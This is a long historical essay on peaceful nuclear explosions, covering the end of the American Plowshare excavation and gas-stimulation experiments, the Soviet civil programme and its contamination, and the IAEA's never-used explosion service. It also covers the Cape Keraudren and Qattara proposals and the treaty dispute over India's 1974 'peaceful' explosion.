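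In December 1970 the commission rejected nuclear excavation in favour of ordinary construction methods. It reported that the technique's technical feasibility remained unproven, according to the Environment & Society Portal, an online archive of environmental history. The commissioners thought that the political and public-relations obstacles could probably be overcome if the technique worked. Their verdict left open whether further experiments might have shown that it was feasible, but without the canal the excavation programme had lost its main intended use. The AEC had planned another cratering test for the canal programme, Sturtevant, but Schooner remained the last American cratering shot.

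### Gas that nobody could sell

The gas experiments had a better chance, because a deep explosion did not throw debris into the air and energy companies were willing to share the cost. Much of the natural gas in the Rocky Mountain states lies in rock so dense that the gas hardly flows into a well. A nuclear explosion would melt and vaporise the surrounding rock, leaving a cavity. The roof would fall in, creating a tall chimney of rubble where gas could collect through cracks in the rock around it. A few months later, drillers would drill into the chimney and bring the gas up.

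The method increased output. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Project Gasbuggy, a plowshare program* reports that production rose to between six and eight times its previous rate. Nordyke found significant gains over nearby conventional wells in all three experiments. But the World Nuclear Association describes the output as lower than expected, and the Center for Land Use Interpretation's *Rio Blanco Nuclear Test Site, Colorado* calls that test only marginally successful. These judgements are compatible, since a very poor well can improve greatly and still produce less than investors hoped.

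The gas was also a worse fuel. The explosion's heat broke down carbonate minerals in the rock, releasing carbon dioxide, which does not burn. The explosion also produced tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Operators could not simply filter it out because it replaced ordinary hydrogen in some of the gas molecules. *Survey of Gas Quality Results from Three Gas-Well-Stimulation Experiments by Nuclear Explosions* (Tewles, 1979) compiles Livermore's measurements, including results from the top and bottom chimneys at Rio Blanco but not the middle one.

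| Dry gas before production testing | Gasbuggy | Rulison | Rio Blanco, top | Rio Blanco, bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 36% | 48% | 60% | 52% |
| Methane | 39% | 33% | 28% | 30% |
| Hydrogen | 16% | 16% | 10% | 15% |
| Total tritium (curies) | 2,010 | 1,310 | 53 | 57 |

A curie is a unit of radioactivity. The table shows that by 1973 the designers had cut the tritium in each chimney to about a thirty-sixth of the amount at Gasbuggy, using a special explosive less than 20 cm wide. The proportion of carbon dioxide had risen, but it depended largely on the local rock and could fall as fresh gas flowed in from the surrounding formation.

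The estimated radiation doses to consumers were small. If all the gas from Gasbuggy had gone to California, residents would have received between 0.05 and 0.28 millirem over the life of the well, depending on where they lived, compared with about 114 millirem a year from natural background radiation. The worst case was Rulison, where a few people in the nearby town of Grand Valley might have received up to 18 millirem in the first year if they burned the gas in unvented appliances. For a fully developed industry supplying California, Tewles cites an estimate that the population's total exposure from the gas would be about 1/250 of its natural exposure. These calculations were made by or for people who wanted the technology to succeed, and they depended on careful mixing of gas from new and old wells.

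No company could sell the gas without permission. According to Tewles, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's licensing work in 1975, would normally act only once a commercial product existed. A company would therefore have had to invest in the wells before it knew whether it could sell the gas. Once it had a product, it would ask the commission to write new rules, which would take about two years and require a statement of the environmental effects, including a comparison of costs and benefits. It would then apply for an exemption so that households could burn the gas without a licence for radioactive material, and the commission might demand another environmental statement.

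Operators burned off the gas from the production tests at the wellhead, which released tritium and radioactive krypton into the air. The Nevada National Security Site's *Plowshare Program* (2023) is therefore misleading when it says there were no radioactive releases because the rock contained the explosions. The rock did hold nearly all the radioactivity at first, although some gas leaked up the cables at Gasbuggy soon after the shot. The releases from the production tests were very small. At Rio Blanco, the estimated dose 50 km downwind was about 0.0003 millirem.

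Some local people did not accept the AEC's view of acceptable risk. Protesters from Aspen travelled to the Rulison site in 1969, as Aspen Journalism's *The Western Slope's nuclear fracking legacy* recounts. By the early 1970s, Nordyke writes, Americans were unlikely to accept any product with added radioactivity, however little it contained. By the time of Rio Blanco, the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 also required federal agencies to study and publish the environmental effects of major projects.

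This resistance was more damaging because of the scale a profitable industry required. A single well could demonstrate the technique, but making a profit would have needed hundreds of wells over several decades, each with one or more nuclear explosions. That prospect discouraged potential investors. The government also made the experiments less attractive to them after Gasbuggy, when it raised the share of field costs it asked industrial partners to pay from half to 90 per cent.

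### Plowshare runs out of money

Plowshare still received $13.7 million in 1970, slightly more than in the mid-1960s. For 1975 the government requested only $7 million, and by 1977 the budget had fallen to $1 million. The programme had set off no civil explosions since Rio Blanco. Work on oil shale, copper ore and gas storage never reached a field experiment, because only the gas projects had attracted enough industrial support.

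Nordyke and the petroleum geologists' association AAPG date the programme's end to 1977, while the World Nuclear Association dates it to 1975. The difference matters little because by 1975 the government was mostly closing down studies. A Livermore paper, *Nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes*, attributes the programme's end to declining industrial interest and public concern about the environment.

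Although the programme has ended, the U.S. Department of Energy will have to monitor both Colorado sites indefinitely. Tritium is the main contaminant deep underground at Rulison, according to the department's *Rulison, Colorado, Site Fact Sheet*. Monitoring will continue even though samples from the nearest working gas wells show no sign that radioactive material from the test has spread to them.

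### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union started later and went much further. Its first peaceful explosion, Chagan, used a 140-kiloton thermonuclear device in a dry riverbed in Kazakhstan. It left a crater 408 metres across, and the crater's raised lip dammed the river during the spring floods. The crater held 6.4 million cubic metres of water and the reservoir behind it another 10 million. Efim Slavsky, the minister responsible for Soviet nuclear weapons, was reportedly the first person to swim in it.

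About a fifth of Chagan's radioactivity escaped into the air. Several days later, radiation on the crater's lip was still strong enough to make a person ill within hours. Nordyke wrote in 1998 that the water was still used for cattle. The World Nuclear Association reports that in the 1990s the water in the crater had about 100 times the radioactivity allowed in drinking water. Soviet planners said they needed more than 50 such reservoirs in dry regions. The Soviet Union carried out one smaller cratering experiment in the same year as Chagan, and later three explosions to test a different way of forming a basin, but it built none of these reservoirs.

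Nordyke's figures show how the programme then turned away from moving earth:

| Purpose | Explosions |
|---|---|
| Sounding the earth's crust with seismic waves | 39 |
| Underground storage cavities | 25 |
| Increasing oil and gas production | 21 |
| Producing heavy elements | 13 |
| Cratering, for reservoirs, dams and a canal | 10 |
| Closing runaway gas wells | 5 |
| Other contained uses and experiments | 9 |

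The most dramatic success was putting out burning gas wells. In December 1963 drillers lost control of a well at Urtabulak in Uzbekistan, which then burned more than 12 million cubic metres of gas a day, enough to supply a large city. Attempts to stop it failed for almost three years. In September 1966 engineers drilled a slanting hole to within about 35 metres of the well, some 1,500 metres down, and set off a 30-kiloton nuclear device. The explosion squeezed the well shut, and the flame went out 23 seconds later.

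Soviet engineers used the technique four more times. Nordyke counts three of these as successes and says the fourth, in northern Russia in 1981, failed, perhaps because the engineers did not know exactly where the well was. The World Nuclear Association describes a 1972 attempt in Ukraine as unsuccessful, while Nordyke lists it as a success. By either count, the method usually worked. Nordyke adds that American crews might have been able to close the wells by ordinary means, so the explosions may have made up for a lack of conventional skill or equipment.

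Explosions also met a more regular need, for storage. The gas fields at Orenburg, Astrakhan and Karachaganak yielded condensate, a valuable liquid fuel, mixed with corrosive hydrogen sulphide. Storing it above ground required expensive pressurised tanks. An explosion in the thick salt near these fields could create a spherical cavity, which operators could fill through the hole used to lower the device. The first cavity, near Orenburg, came into use within about six months of an explosion in June 1970 and served for 18 years. Altogether the three projects created more than 800,000 cubic metres of space.

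For seismic sounding, the Ministry of Geology set off three or four nuclear explosions along each survey line of up to 4,000 km and recorded the waves on hundreds of portable instruments. Conventional surveys rarely reached below about 35 km, but the nuclear surveys could reveal structures 200 to 300 km down. The Russian atomic energy ministry claims that the results helped confirm about 20 gas deposits, though relatively little of the work has been published.

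Explosions also reportedly increased oil and gas production. At one Siberian gas field, a well that had produced at most 5,000 cubic metres a day delivered more than 100,000 after a 15-kiloton explosion nearby. Several oil fields had reported increases of 40 to 80 per cent. These results come largely from the ministry that promoted the method, and it has released few details that would let outsiders check the costs.

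Soviet planners wanted to divert water from the Pechora, a river that flows to the Arctic, into the Volga basin. They proposed several hundred nuclear explosions to dig 65 km of a 112-km canal, and expected the canal to cost between a third and a half as much as it would with conventional digging. The full-scale test, Taiga, used three 15-kiloton charges placed in a row. It dug a trench 700 metres long and 340 metres wide, but the waterlogged sides slumped, the same problem that the American engineers had feared, and left it only 10 to 15 metres deep. Nordyke concludes that, by almost any measure, nuclear excavation was probably unsuitable for the southern part of the route. Soviet officials kept the canal in their plans for years, but environmental objections to diverting rivers had ended the scheme by the mid-1980s.

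Some of the explosions may not have been civil. Unconfirmed newspaper reports suggest that three shots on the Mangyshlak plateau near the Caspian, officially for reservoir work, were part of a search for a new weapons test site. Nordyke also suspects that several large explosions at Azgir, north of the Caspian, were weapon tests. The count of 122 may therefore overstate the civil effort, though the doubtful cases are a small part of that total.

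### Accidents and contamination

Radioactive gas escaped at 26 Soviet sites, mostly when workers re-entered the cavities or put them to use. The worst prompt release from a contained explosion came from Kraton-3, a seismic shot in Siberia in August 1978. Drilling or sealing the hole had melted the surrounding permafrost, and the seal failed. The wind carried measurable radioactivity 150 km across forest and tundra. The authorities later decontaminated the area but kept an exclusion zone about 2 km in radius.

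Water caused slower damage. Salt cavities are safe only while they stay dry, because water can dissolve the radioactive residue at the bottom. Six of the 23 cavities in the main storage projects flooded. At Astrakhan, empty cavities shrank by as much as 40 per cent under the pressure of the surrounding salt. One report describes radioactive springs there, but Russian officials say that no contaminated brine has reached the surface.

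Two explosions in 1969 increased production at the Osa oilfield near Perm, but by 1978 radioactive caesium and strontium had begun to appear in its wells. Over the next ten years the contamination spread to about 65 wells. Refineries refused the oil, which suggests that resistance from industry, as well as consumers' fears, was an obstacle to selling contaminated fuel.

The Soviet public knew little of this. In 1979 engineers exploded a small device in a Ukrainian coal mine to release dangerous pockets of gas, without telling the people who lived nearby. Official figures show fewer and weaker gas bursts afterwards, but nobody repeated the experiment, and the mine's director later said the explosion had produced essentially no benefit.

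### Why the Soviet programme lasted longer and supplied nobody else

The Soviet programme's customers were government ministries, which could use a cavity or a seismic survey without persuading a company to invest or households to buy the product. Secrecy protected them from local opposition, and the country had vast, thinly populated territory. The programme was successful enough that Livermore's *Review of Soviet data on the peaceful uses of nuclear explosions*, from the early 1970s, said it must be approaching routine industrial use in some areas. The explosions continued until 1988, and a moratorium on all nuclear explosions ended the programme the following year.

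These advantages were hard to reproduce abroad. A foreign government would have had to let Soviet weapons specialists work on its territory, and its citizens might have objected as Americans did. The applications the Soviet Union used most often also suited its own circumstances, such as corrosive gas deposits near thick beds of salt and a territory large enough for seismic lines across a continent. Few other countries had both the need and the space. Soviet scientists described some of their work at IAEA meetings in the early 1970s but withheld most of the technical results and the locations, which would have made it hard for a potential customer to judge the service. These reasons are only probable, because no foreign project got far enough to test them.

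### Weighing the causes

Public opposition explains a good deal of the American gas programme's decline, but much less about why cratering ended. The Soviet authorities faced little open opposition in the early 1970s, yet they fired their last cratering shot in 1974, only six years after the Americans. Both countries had run into unstable ground and debris that crossed borders. Engineers needed larger experiments to prove the method, but these risked breaking the treaty, and governments had little reason to amend it for an unproven method.

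For gas, the presence of radioactivity mattered more than the amount. Rio Blanco's designers reduced the tritium dramatically but still could not sell the gas. Even with a more tolerant public, they would have needed hundreds of explosions to make a difference to the national gas supply. James Schlesinger, who joined the AEC in 1971, saw this as the basic flaw of civil explosions in general. He thought they could matter economically only if the country used them widely, but every new site was another possible source of contamination. The Soviet programme bore out his concern about contamination, leaving more than 100 sites that the authorities must restrict and monitor permanently.

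Cost is harder to assess, since nobody finished a large nuclear excavation to compare with a conventional one. Nuclear digging was estimated to be much cheaper, but the estimates assumed that the craters would hold their shape. Demand was low even where the technique worked and the state was paying. Two deep explosions near Sterlitamak in the southern Urals created space for liquid industrial waste, and one of the wells received more than 23 million cubic metres between 1976 and 1993. Nordyke found it curious that no other Soviet factory adopted the method.

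By the mid-1970s the United States therefore had no commercial application to offer under Article V. The Soviet position was less clear, because the Soviet gas industry was already storing fuel in cavities made by nuclear explosions. If that counted as a developed application, the Soviet Union had a duty to make it available to non-nuclear-weapon states that had joined the treaty, even on the narrow American reading of the article.

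## The international service that was designed and never used, 1968 to 1979

Article V left open which international body would handle requests for explosions and what the special agreement would contain. Governments took up both questions soon after the treaty opened for signature. In August and September 1968, the Conference of Non-Nuclear-Weapon States met in Geneva and adopted a resolution on peaceful nuclear explosions. Mexico gave the conference draft articles for an international programme to provide such explosions. That December, the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to report on establishing an explosion service within the IAEA.

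Forty governments had replied by September 1969, and the United Nations' *Establishment, Within the Framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1969) reproduces their replies. Many governments expected the technology to become useful, but not soon. Britain thought wide use unlikely for another five years, and West Germany considered it too early to give the IAEA a specific role in projects. The governments disagreed mainly about how much power the service should have over suppliers and which countries it should serve.

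### A development agency or an intermediary

Mexico modelled its proposed service on the UN Development Programme, which gives technical assistance to poorer countries. Mexico wanted the service to narrow the economic gap between northern and southern nations. A government would make its agreement with the service, so it would not have to deal directly with a supplier. Each year the nuclear-weapon states would make enough devices available for every project the service had approved, but their own technicians would keep and fire the devices.

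The IAEA's Board of Governors described a more modest arrangement in June 1969:

| | Mexico's plan | The IAEA Board's report |
|---|---|---|
| The body | An autonomous service within the IAEA's framework | An existing department of the IAEA |
| The agreement | Between the service and the requesting state | Between the requesting state, the supplier it had chosen and the IAEA |
| The devices | Enough each year for all approved projects | No reserve; the IAEA acts as intermediary |
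| Costs besides the device | Shared according to countries' resources | The IAEA could help the requesting state seek outside finance |

Mexico's plan would have required suppliers to meet approved requests, while the Board's plan left each request to negotiation. Canada, which supported the Board, said the decision to provide an explosion "must necessarily rest with the supplying States". It did not want the IAEA to choose between competing requests or to have to find a supplier. Australia opposed any controlling role for the IAEA unless both the supplier and the recipient asked for one. The Soviet Union saw no need for a separate service. The United States repeated its assurance that devices would not be scarce once the technology was in commercial use, which would have made an international system of priorities unnecessary.

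Sweden thought the IAEA was well suited to provide information, technical help and observation, but not to decide whether an explosion could go ahead. If a future treaty banned all nuclear tests, permission for a civil explosion might amount to waiving that ban, so Sweden wanted the decision made by a more central UN body or by the parties to the relevant treaties. Iran proposed compulsory economic studies, partly because an explosion that made no economic sense might have another purpose. Jamaica complained that the IAEA's Board favoured countries with advanced nuclear industries.

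The IAEA had practical advantages because it already reviewed reactor safety and arranged supplies of nuclear material between states, and its statute was broad enough to cover explosions. The Secretary-General concluded that it should take on the service and let the details develop gradually. The Board had likewise recommended starting with the exchange of information because the technology was still experimental. This approach avoided creating a department that might have no customers, but it left governments that were considering a project unable to know what it would cost or whether any supplier would accept it.

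### Whether a state had to join the treaty

The choice of the IAEA made it harder to decide who could benefit, because the IAEA's members and the NPT's parties were not the same states. Spain argued that the IAEA's statute required the agency to offer the service to all members, whether or not they had signed another treaty. Brazil agreed, and added that countries using the service should keep the right to make their own civil nuclear explosives. Mexico wanted to include any state that had renounced nuclear weapons in a binding treaty with international controls, including parties to the Treaty of Tlatelolco. Others wanted to limit the service to NPT parties.

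The stricter view followed from the bargain in the treaty. If access to peaceful explosions was compensation for giving up nuclear explosives, a state that had not given them up had no claim to it, and offering it access anyway would remove a reason to join. The argument for including non-parties was that supplying an explosion would not give them a weapon and might weaken their case for developing their own explosives. This argument was weakest for Brazil, which wanted both supplied explosions and explosives of its own.

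The two main suppliers had not agreed on whether states outside the treaty would be eligible. Booker (1969), in *Submission from Booker to Hasluck*, a memorandum to Australia's foreign minister, reported that the Soviet Union had declared them ineligible, while the United States had not committed itself. The General Assembly voted in December 1969, with 80 states in favour, one against and 37 abstaining.

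In May 1975 the parties held their first conference to review the treaty. Delcoigne, a member of the IAEA's unit for peaceful nuclear explosions, reported in *A Review of IAEA Activities Relating to PNE* (1975) that the conference's final declaration considered the IAEA the "appropriate international body" through which any non-nuclear-weapon state could receive the benefits of these explosions. The declaration settled which body would handle requests and opened the service to states outside the treaty.

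The concession to non-parties was odd, given other complaints at the conference. According to Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995*, several non-nuclear-weapon states objected that non-parties could import nuclear materials without submitting all their civil nuclear activities to inspection. The declaration now gave non-parties access to another of the treaty's benefits. It did not amend Article V, however, so only parties could claim that suppliers had a legal duty to them. Suppliers also gave up little, since none had yet offered anyone a commercial explosion.

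### How a request would have worked

The IAEA assembled the procedure in stages. The Board's 1969 report outlined the assistance it could offer. In June 1972 the Board approved rules for observers, which appeared as the IAEA's *Guidelines for the International Observation by the Agency of Nuclear Explosions* (1973). In September 1974 it approved procedures for the early stages of a request, which an international group of experts had drawn up. A project that followed all of them would have gone through these steps:

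1. **Feasibility study.** The requesting state would examine the expected effects on the ground, the risks to health, the radioactivity and the costs. It could do this alone or ask the IAEA for help. For a safety review, it would normally choose international experts from an IAEA list, and their advice would bind nobody.
2. **Service agreement.** The state would choose a supplier, and the two would agree terms with the IAEA.
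3. **Observation agreement.** At least 60 days before any part of the device left the supplier's territory, the same three parties would conclude an agreement on observation. It would state the project's purpose, the number of canisters holding the explosives, the approximate yield of each, how deep they would go and what the explosion should do to the ground. Either state could reject a proposed observer.
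4. **Arrival.** Observation would begin when the device left the supplier's territory or a means of transport under the supplier's control, whichever happened later. The supplier could invite observers earlier to put seals on the containers.
5. **Round-the-clock watch.** Observers would keep the device under surveillance 24 hours a day until the supplier fired it or took it home. They could watch the outside of any building where specialists were working on it. Once the device was underground, they would watch the surface above it.
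6. **Firing.** Observers would confirm that the device had exploded. For a contained explosion, instruments that measured ground motion could give the approximate yield. Observers would also check that the explosion had served its declared purpose.
7. **Reports.** The observers would send an interim report to the IAEA's Director General within 90 days of each explosion. After the observation ended, he would issue a final record, and the two states would have 30 days to send it to the Board with a report of their own. The Board would then report to all member states.

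The guidelines allowed special measures in an emergency, such as a burning gas well, but only with the Board's specific approval. If observers saw a possible breach, they would report it at once to the Director General and the supplier's representative. The IAEA would inform its members and could, if the Board approved, ask the supplier to remove the device, but it had no power to seize it. If the observers failed to do their work through no fault of the two states, the project could go ahead without them.

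### Observers who could not look inside

The observers had to confirm that the explosion was civil without learning how the explosive worked. An observer who looked inside the canister might learn information that the NPT was meant to keep from spreading. The guidelines therefore limited observers to the outside of the canister and allowed only the supplier's authorised nationals access to the inside. The supplier would also declare which documents contained design information, and observers would guard these without reading them.

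The secrecy could continue after the explosion, because radioactive material left underground might reveal something about the device. The supplier could ask observers to make sure that nobody collected the material, so a recipient might have had to accept restrictions on part of its own new harbour or gas field for a specified period.

Observers had to judge the purpose from outward signs, such as whether the yield, depth and resulting crater or cavity matched the plan. These checks were well suited to detecting a recipient that tried to take or study the device, but much less useful against a supplier testing a new weapon design, because the new design could dig a harbour as planned and still give the supplier military data.

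The basic purpose of the IAEA guidelines was to prevent breaches of Articles I and II, and they did not attempt to close this gap. They applied only to explosions in non-nuclear-weapon states, so they would not have covered the domestic American and Soviet programmes. They gave the IAEA no reliable way to detect the disguised weapon tests that Sweden had warned about in 1968.

### The countries that asked

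By the end of 1974 the IAEA had a register of states willing to supply explosions or related advice, but very few governments had approached the agency. Delcoigne reports two official requests since 1969 for information on techniques, one from Romania about oil wells and one from Czechoslovakia about increasing gas production. He also describes a 1971 enquiry from Madagascar's Department of Mines and Power, which asked whether a nuclear explosion could remove a rock obstruction from a planned harbour. The IAEA contacted France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, and all four offered experts to assess the idea. The IAEA passed on the offers, and the matter went no further. By late 1975 no country had asked for help with a defined project.

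The IAEA had also given Panama technical assistance in studying the health and safety aspects of the proposed sea-level canal, an American project that ended with the canal commission's verdict in 1970.

### Cape Keraudren

The most advanced plan to supply a nuclear explosion to another country was for the Australian harbour that Senator Fulbright had asked Seaborg about, at Cape Keraudren on the remote north-western coast. Western Australia's government had been interested in nuclear excavation since the early 1960s. According to the State Library of Western Australia's *Operation Plowshare*, it first considered deepening the harbour at Geraldton, then looked further north as iron-ore mining expanded and Japan ordered larger ships. The Cape Keraudren harbour was to serve Sentinel Mining's iron-ore operations at Nimmingarra, according to the Albany Advertiser.

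According to *Proliferation Down Under* (Broderick 2014), President Johnson's administration offered to supply and place the devices free of charge. The offer was more generous than Article V's promise of a low price. The American government also stood to benefit, because a successful harbour would demonstrate the technique to possible customers and to Panama, where the AEC hoped to dig its canal.

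In February 1969 Australia announced a joint feasibility study with the United States. In *Australian Plans for Cape Keraudren Feasibility Study*, Fairbairn (1969), the minister for national development, described how engineers would fire five 200-kiloton devices simultaneously. The planners expected the explosions to create a harbour about 1,830 metres long, 400 to 490 metres wide and 90 to 120 metres deep, which could take ships of up to about 150,000 tonnes.

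The 1963 Test Ban Treaty posed an obvious legal problem for the plan. Besides its rule on debris, the treaty prohibits explosions under water, and these charges would presumably go off under the seabed in Australia's territorial waters. Booker suggested three ways round the treaty: a private understanding with the Soviet Union, an understanding among all 89 parties, or a procedure that governments would negotiate as part of carrying out Article V. The first might offend non-aligned countries, and the second would take a long time.

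The third was awkward because Australia had not signed the NPT. Booker expected countries that had joined the treaty to object if a country outside it received the first peaceful explosion. Australia asked the Americans not to mention the NPT in their press statements, and they agreed.

Some Australian officials also hoped the project would bring them closer to a weapon. Broderick reports that the Australian Atomic Energy Commission privately welcomed civil explosions as a way to have thermonuclear devices on Australian soil that could substitute for weapons. In 1968 a senior official told Prime Minister John Gorton that freedom to pursue peaceful nuclear development would cut the time needed to produce nuclear weapons to about three years. American custody of the devices would have limited what Australia could gain from the harbour itself, but the officials' hopes show why the observation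 guidelines later put so much emphasis on custody.

The public had been told about the harbour but not about these hopes, and some early reactions focused on contamination. *The Instant Harbour*, a New Zealand newspaper editorial of 26 February 1969, said engineers could avoid the problem by making the crater inland, decontaminating it and then breaking through to the sea by ordinary means. But it said the cost would virtually rule this out.

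The study did not lead to an explosion. The 1963 treaty gave both governments a strong reason to stop, but commercial reasons may have mattered too, because the harbour depended on one company's mining plans.

### The Qattara Depression

Egypt considered a much larger project, a canal from the Mediterranean to the Qattara Depression, a vast desert basin below sea level in the north-west of the country. Seawater would drive turbines as it flowed down into the basin. Egypt described the plan to the IAEA in a paper published in the agency's *Advances in the Application of Nuclear Energy for Peaceful Purposes* (1976). Hydroelectric power had met 64 per cent of the country's electricity consumption in 1975, but Egypt expected this to fall to about 38 per cent by 1985, which would mean burning much more fossil fuel.

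The Livermore laboratory in California studied how nuclear explosives could dig the canal. According to *Excavation of a Qattara Canal in Egypt*, the canal would be about 73 km long and would require explosions of about 200 to 1,750 kilotons. To examine the ground, crews drilled four holes near the route, the deepest reaching 701 metres. The laboratory then predicted the craters by computer, and its *Summary report of results of LLL cratering calculations for the Qattara project* gives the expected shapes for charges of 200, 400 and 800 kilotons.

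These calculations could help engineers choose yields and depths, but could not solve the problem of fallout. The largest planned charge was about 58 times as powerful as Schooner, whose debris had reached Canada, so the project would almost certainly have needed an amendment to the 1963 treaty. Nobody dug the canal, but the idea of flooding the depression lasted much longer than the plan to use nuclear explosives. Business Today Egypt's *Egypt reviews Qattara Depression project, rejects Mediterranean Flooding plan* (2026) reported that Egypt's government said in May 2026 that a ministerial committee had ruled out filling the depression with seawater because of environmental, economic and technical risks.

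### Panels and the advisory group

Meanwhile, the IAEA collected information. A working group it convened in December 1969 recommended a series of technical panels, a bibliography and an introductory review of the technology. The panels met in Vienna in March 1970, January 1971 and November 1972, and a fourth technical meeting followed in January 1975. They discussed how contained and cratering explosions behaved, their industrial uses, and the safety and economics of particular projects. India reported on its own explosion at the 1975 meeting, and the IAEA held another meeting in 1976.

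These meetings gave countries without a programme some access to American and Soviet results, but contributed less to the design of a service. According to a British account, *Report on the Third IAEA Panel on "Peaceful Nuclear Explosions"*, the 1972 agenda set aside most of Thursday to discuss the IAEA's role, but the technical papers continued until the middle of that afternoon.

In June 1975, shortly after the review conference, the IAEA's Board created an advisory group on peaceful nuclear explosions. The United Nations' *Report of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1975) reproduces its instructions. The Board asked the group to study procedures, law, safety and costs, including whether ordinary methods would be cheaper. It also asked for advice on how to set up an international service and on the "structure and content of agreements necessary under Article V". The final report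 was due within eighteen months if possible.

Thirty-nine states attended the first meeting in September 1975. India, Pakistan, South Africa and France took part, although none had joined the NPT. The chairman was A. R. W. Wilson, the Australian scientist who had led his country's side of the Cape Keraudren study and advised Panama for the IAEA.

The group took longer than the Board had hoped. It met again from 31 May to 11 June 1976, and a British minister told Parliament that he did not expect its report before February 1977 (Hansard, 1976). The Board adopted the report in September 1977. In January 1978, a member of the House of Lords asked whether it had been published, since governments were by then negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. A minister replied that the IAEA had distributed it to member governments (Hansard, 1978).

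### The agreement that never came

Governments never concluded the special international agreement that Article V required for the international route. In 1969 they had not agreed on which forum should draft it. Mexico wanted the UN General Assembly to draft it, Sweden preferred to begin in the Geneva disarmament committee, and Italy thought the NPT's signatories should choose the international body once the treaty was in force. The United States considered the IAEA the best place to work out the details.

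Article V called for early negotiations, but five years after the treaty entered into force the IAEA's Board was still asking for advice on what an agreement should contain. Preparatory work took place, but there is little sign that governments ever negotiated over a text. The advisory group's 1977 report did not lead to an agreement.

The delay broke the treaty's timetable, at least in spirit, but it probably did not prevent any explosion. A country with a sound project and a willing supplier could have used the bilateral route, provided the explosion complied with the 1963 treaty. The IAEA had rules for observing such explosions from 1972. The larger obstacle was that the suppliers had not developed a use that foreign governments wanted enough to request. Without a real project, governments had little reason to settle the difficult questions of who would pay, who would decide and whether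 a supplier could refuse.

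## India's 1974 explosion and the claim to a device of one's own

While the IAEA was drawing up rules for explosions that nuclear-weapon states would carry out for others, India was building a device of its own. It fired the device under the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974 and called the event a "peaceful nuclear explosion". India had refused to join the NPT, so the treaty's ban on nuclear explosives did not apply to it. But it had promised Canada and the United States that it would use their nuclear supplies peacefully, and the plutonium in the device came from a reactor that both countries had helped start.

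### The reactor at Trombay

In April 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor under the Colombo Plan, an aid scheme for Asia. According to *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), an archive's summary of the agreement, Canada would pay the external costs of designing, making and installing the reactor and would train Indian staff. India would provide the site, labour and local materials, and would use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. The United States sold India the heavy water, which slows neutrons enough for natural uranium to sustain a chain reaction. The reactor, named CIRUS from the initials of Canada, India and the United States, began operating in 1960.

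A reactor of this kind turns part of its uranium fuel into plutonium. To recover the plutonium, India needed a chemical plant to dissolve the used fuel. It opened one at Trombay, near Bombay, in January 1965, according to *Ploughshares and Swords*, a history of the Indian programme (Sarkar, 2022).

Canada had little means of checking what happened next. It had negotiated the agreement before the IAEA existed, and the agreement's safeguards (the inspections and accounts that track nuclear material) were minimal, as the National Security Archive notes. Safeguards were stronger at a power station Canada later helped India build in Rajasthan. The IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement Between the Agency, Canada and India* (1974) reproduces the arrangement under which the agency inspected the station.

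In May 1964 the US State Department's intelligence bureau concluded that India could begin developing nuclear weapons if it chose to, The Hindu reported after the document's release. The analysts had noticed that India changed the fuel at Trombay about every six months. Short stays in a reactor produce plutonium that is better suited to explosives, because longer ones add isotopes that make a bomb harder to design. But the analysts had no evidence of a weapons programme. In June 1968 Canadian inspectors at Trombay were unsettled by data suggesting that India was heading towards a nuclear device, according to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022).

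### What "peaceful purposes" allowed

India could argue that nothing it had signed forbade the explosion. It had not joined the NPT, and the 1963 Test Ban Treaty, which it had joined, allowed contained underground explosions. The only other limits were in its supply contracts, which restricted India to peaceful purposes but did not specify whether these could include an explosion. India insisted that it was free to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose, including explosions.

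The American contract for the heavy water, signed in March 1960, restricted its use to "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes". In September 1970 the State Department (1970) told its embassy in New Delhi by telegram that it would not accept an explosive made with CIRUS plutonium as peaceful research under the contract, whatever India meant to do with it. It reasoned that the technology of civil explosives was indistinguishable from that of weapons, so developing one was "tantamount" to developing the other. It added that any other position would conflict with American law and with American obligations under the NPT.

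The department was not sure that India understood this, and asked the embassy whether to raise it at a high level. In October it cautioned the Indian government that a test would be incompatible with the two countries' nuclear agreements, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011). After India stopped releasing figures on its plutonium production, Canadian Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau told the Indians directly that they should not use Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device.

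India's reading of the contracts was stronger than the suppliers admitted. The United States had been promoting explosions as civil engineering for almost two years when it sold the heavy water. Article V speaks of "peaceful applications of nuclear explosions". If an AEC canal blast was peaceful, the word "peaceful" could not by itself rule out an Indian one. The Canadian agreement was older than Plowshare, and its drafters probably never considered the question.

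The suppliers' better argument was that an American civil explosion left the number of countries with nuclear explosives unchanged, while an Indian one would increase it. The contracts did not make this distinction. After the warnings, India could not claim to have misunderstood its suppliers, but they could not change a contract by announcing their interpretation of it ten years later.

The Carnegie Endowment (2006), an American research institute, accuses India of cheating on its commitments. That verdict is fair if the device was really a weapon test, because India would then have broken its promise even as India itself interpreted it. If India honestly meant the explosion for civil purposes, the wording of the promise leaves room for doubt about whether India broke it.

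Western governments had foreseen the dispute. Sarkar calls the ambiguity the "Plowshare loophole" and shows that American intelligence described it in October 1965. The analysts wrote that India might test a device underground and say it was exploring civil uses. It could then claim the prestige of a nuclear explosion without admitting that it had broken its agreement with Canada. A British panel reached the same conclusion in 1966.

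Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, visited India in January 1967 and told Vikram Sarabhai, the head of the Indian programme, that the United States regarded civil explosives as equivalent to weapons. Sarabhai replied that the NPT, then under negotiation, ought not to prevent countries from developing them. According to Sarkar, Seaborg conceded that the treaty would leave them legal. The final text barred every non-nuclear-weapon state that joined from developing civil explosives, which was one reason for India to stay out.

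### From a price list to a shaft in the desert

India's interest in explosions grew after China's first nuclear test in October 1964. Sarabhai's predecessor, the physicist Homi Bhabha, tried to win political support for an Indian explosion by giving very low estimates of its cost. He once claimed that India could set off two megatons for $600,000. He took the figure from an American report on Plowshare, and it matches the AEC's published charge for a device of that size. But that charge assumed routine production, so it didn't show what India would pay for its first device.

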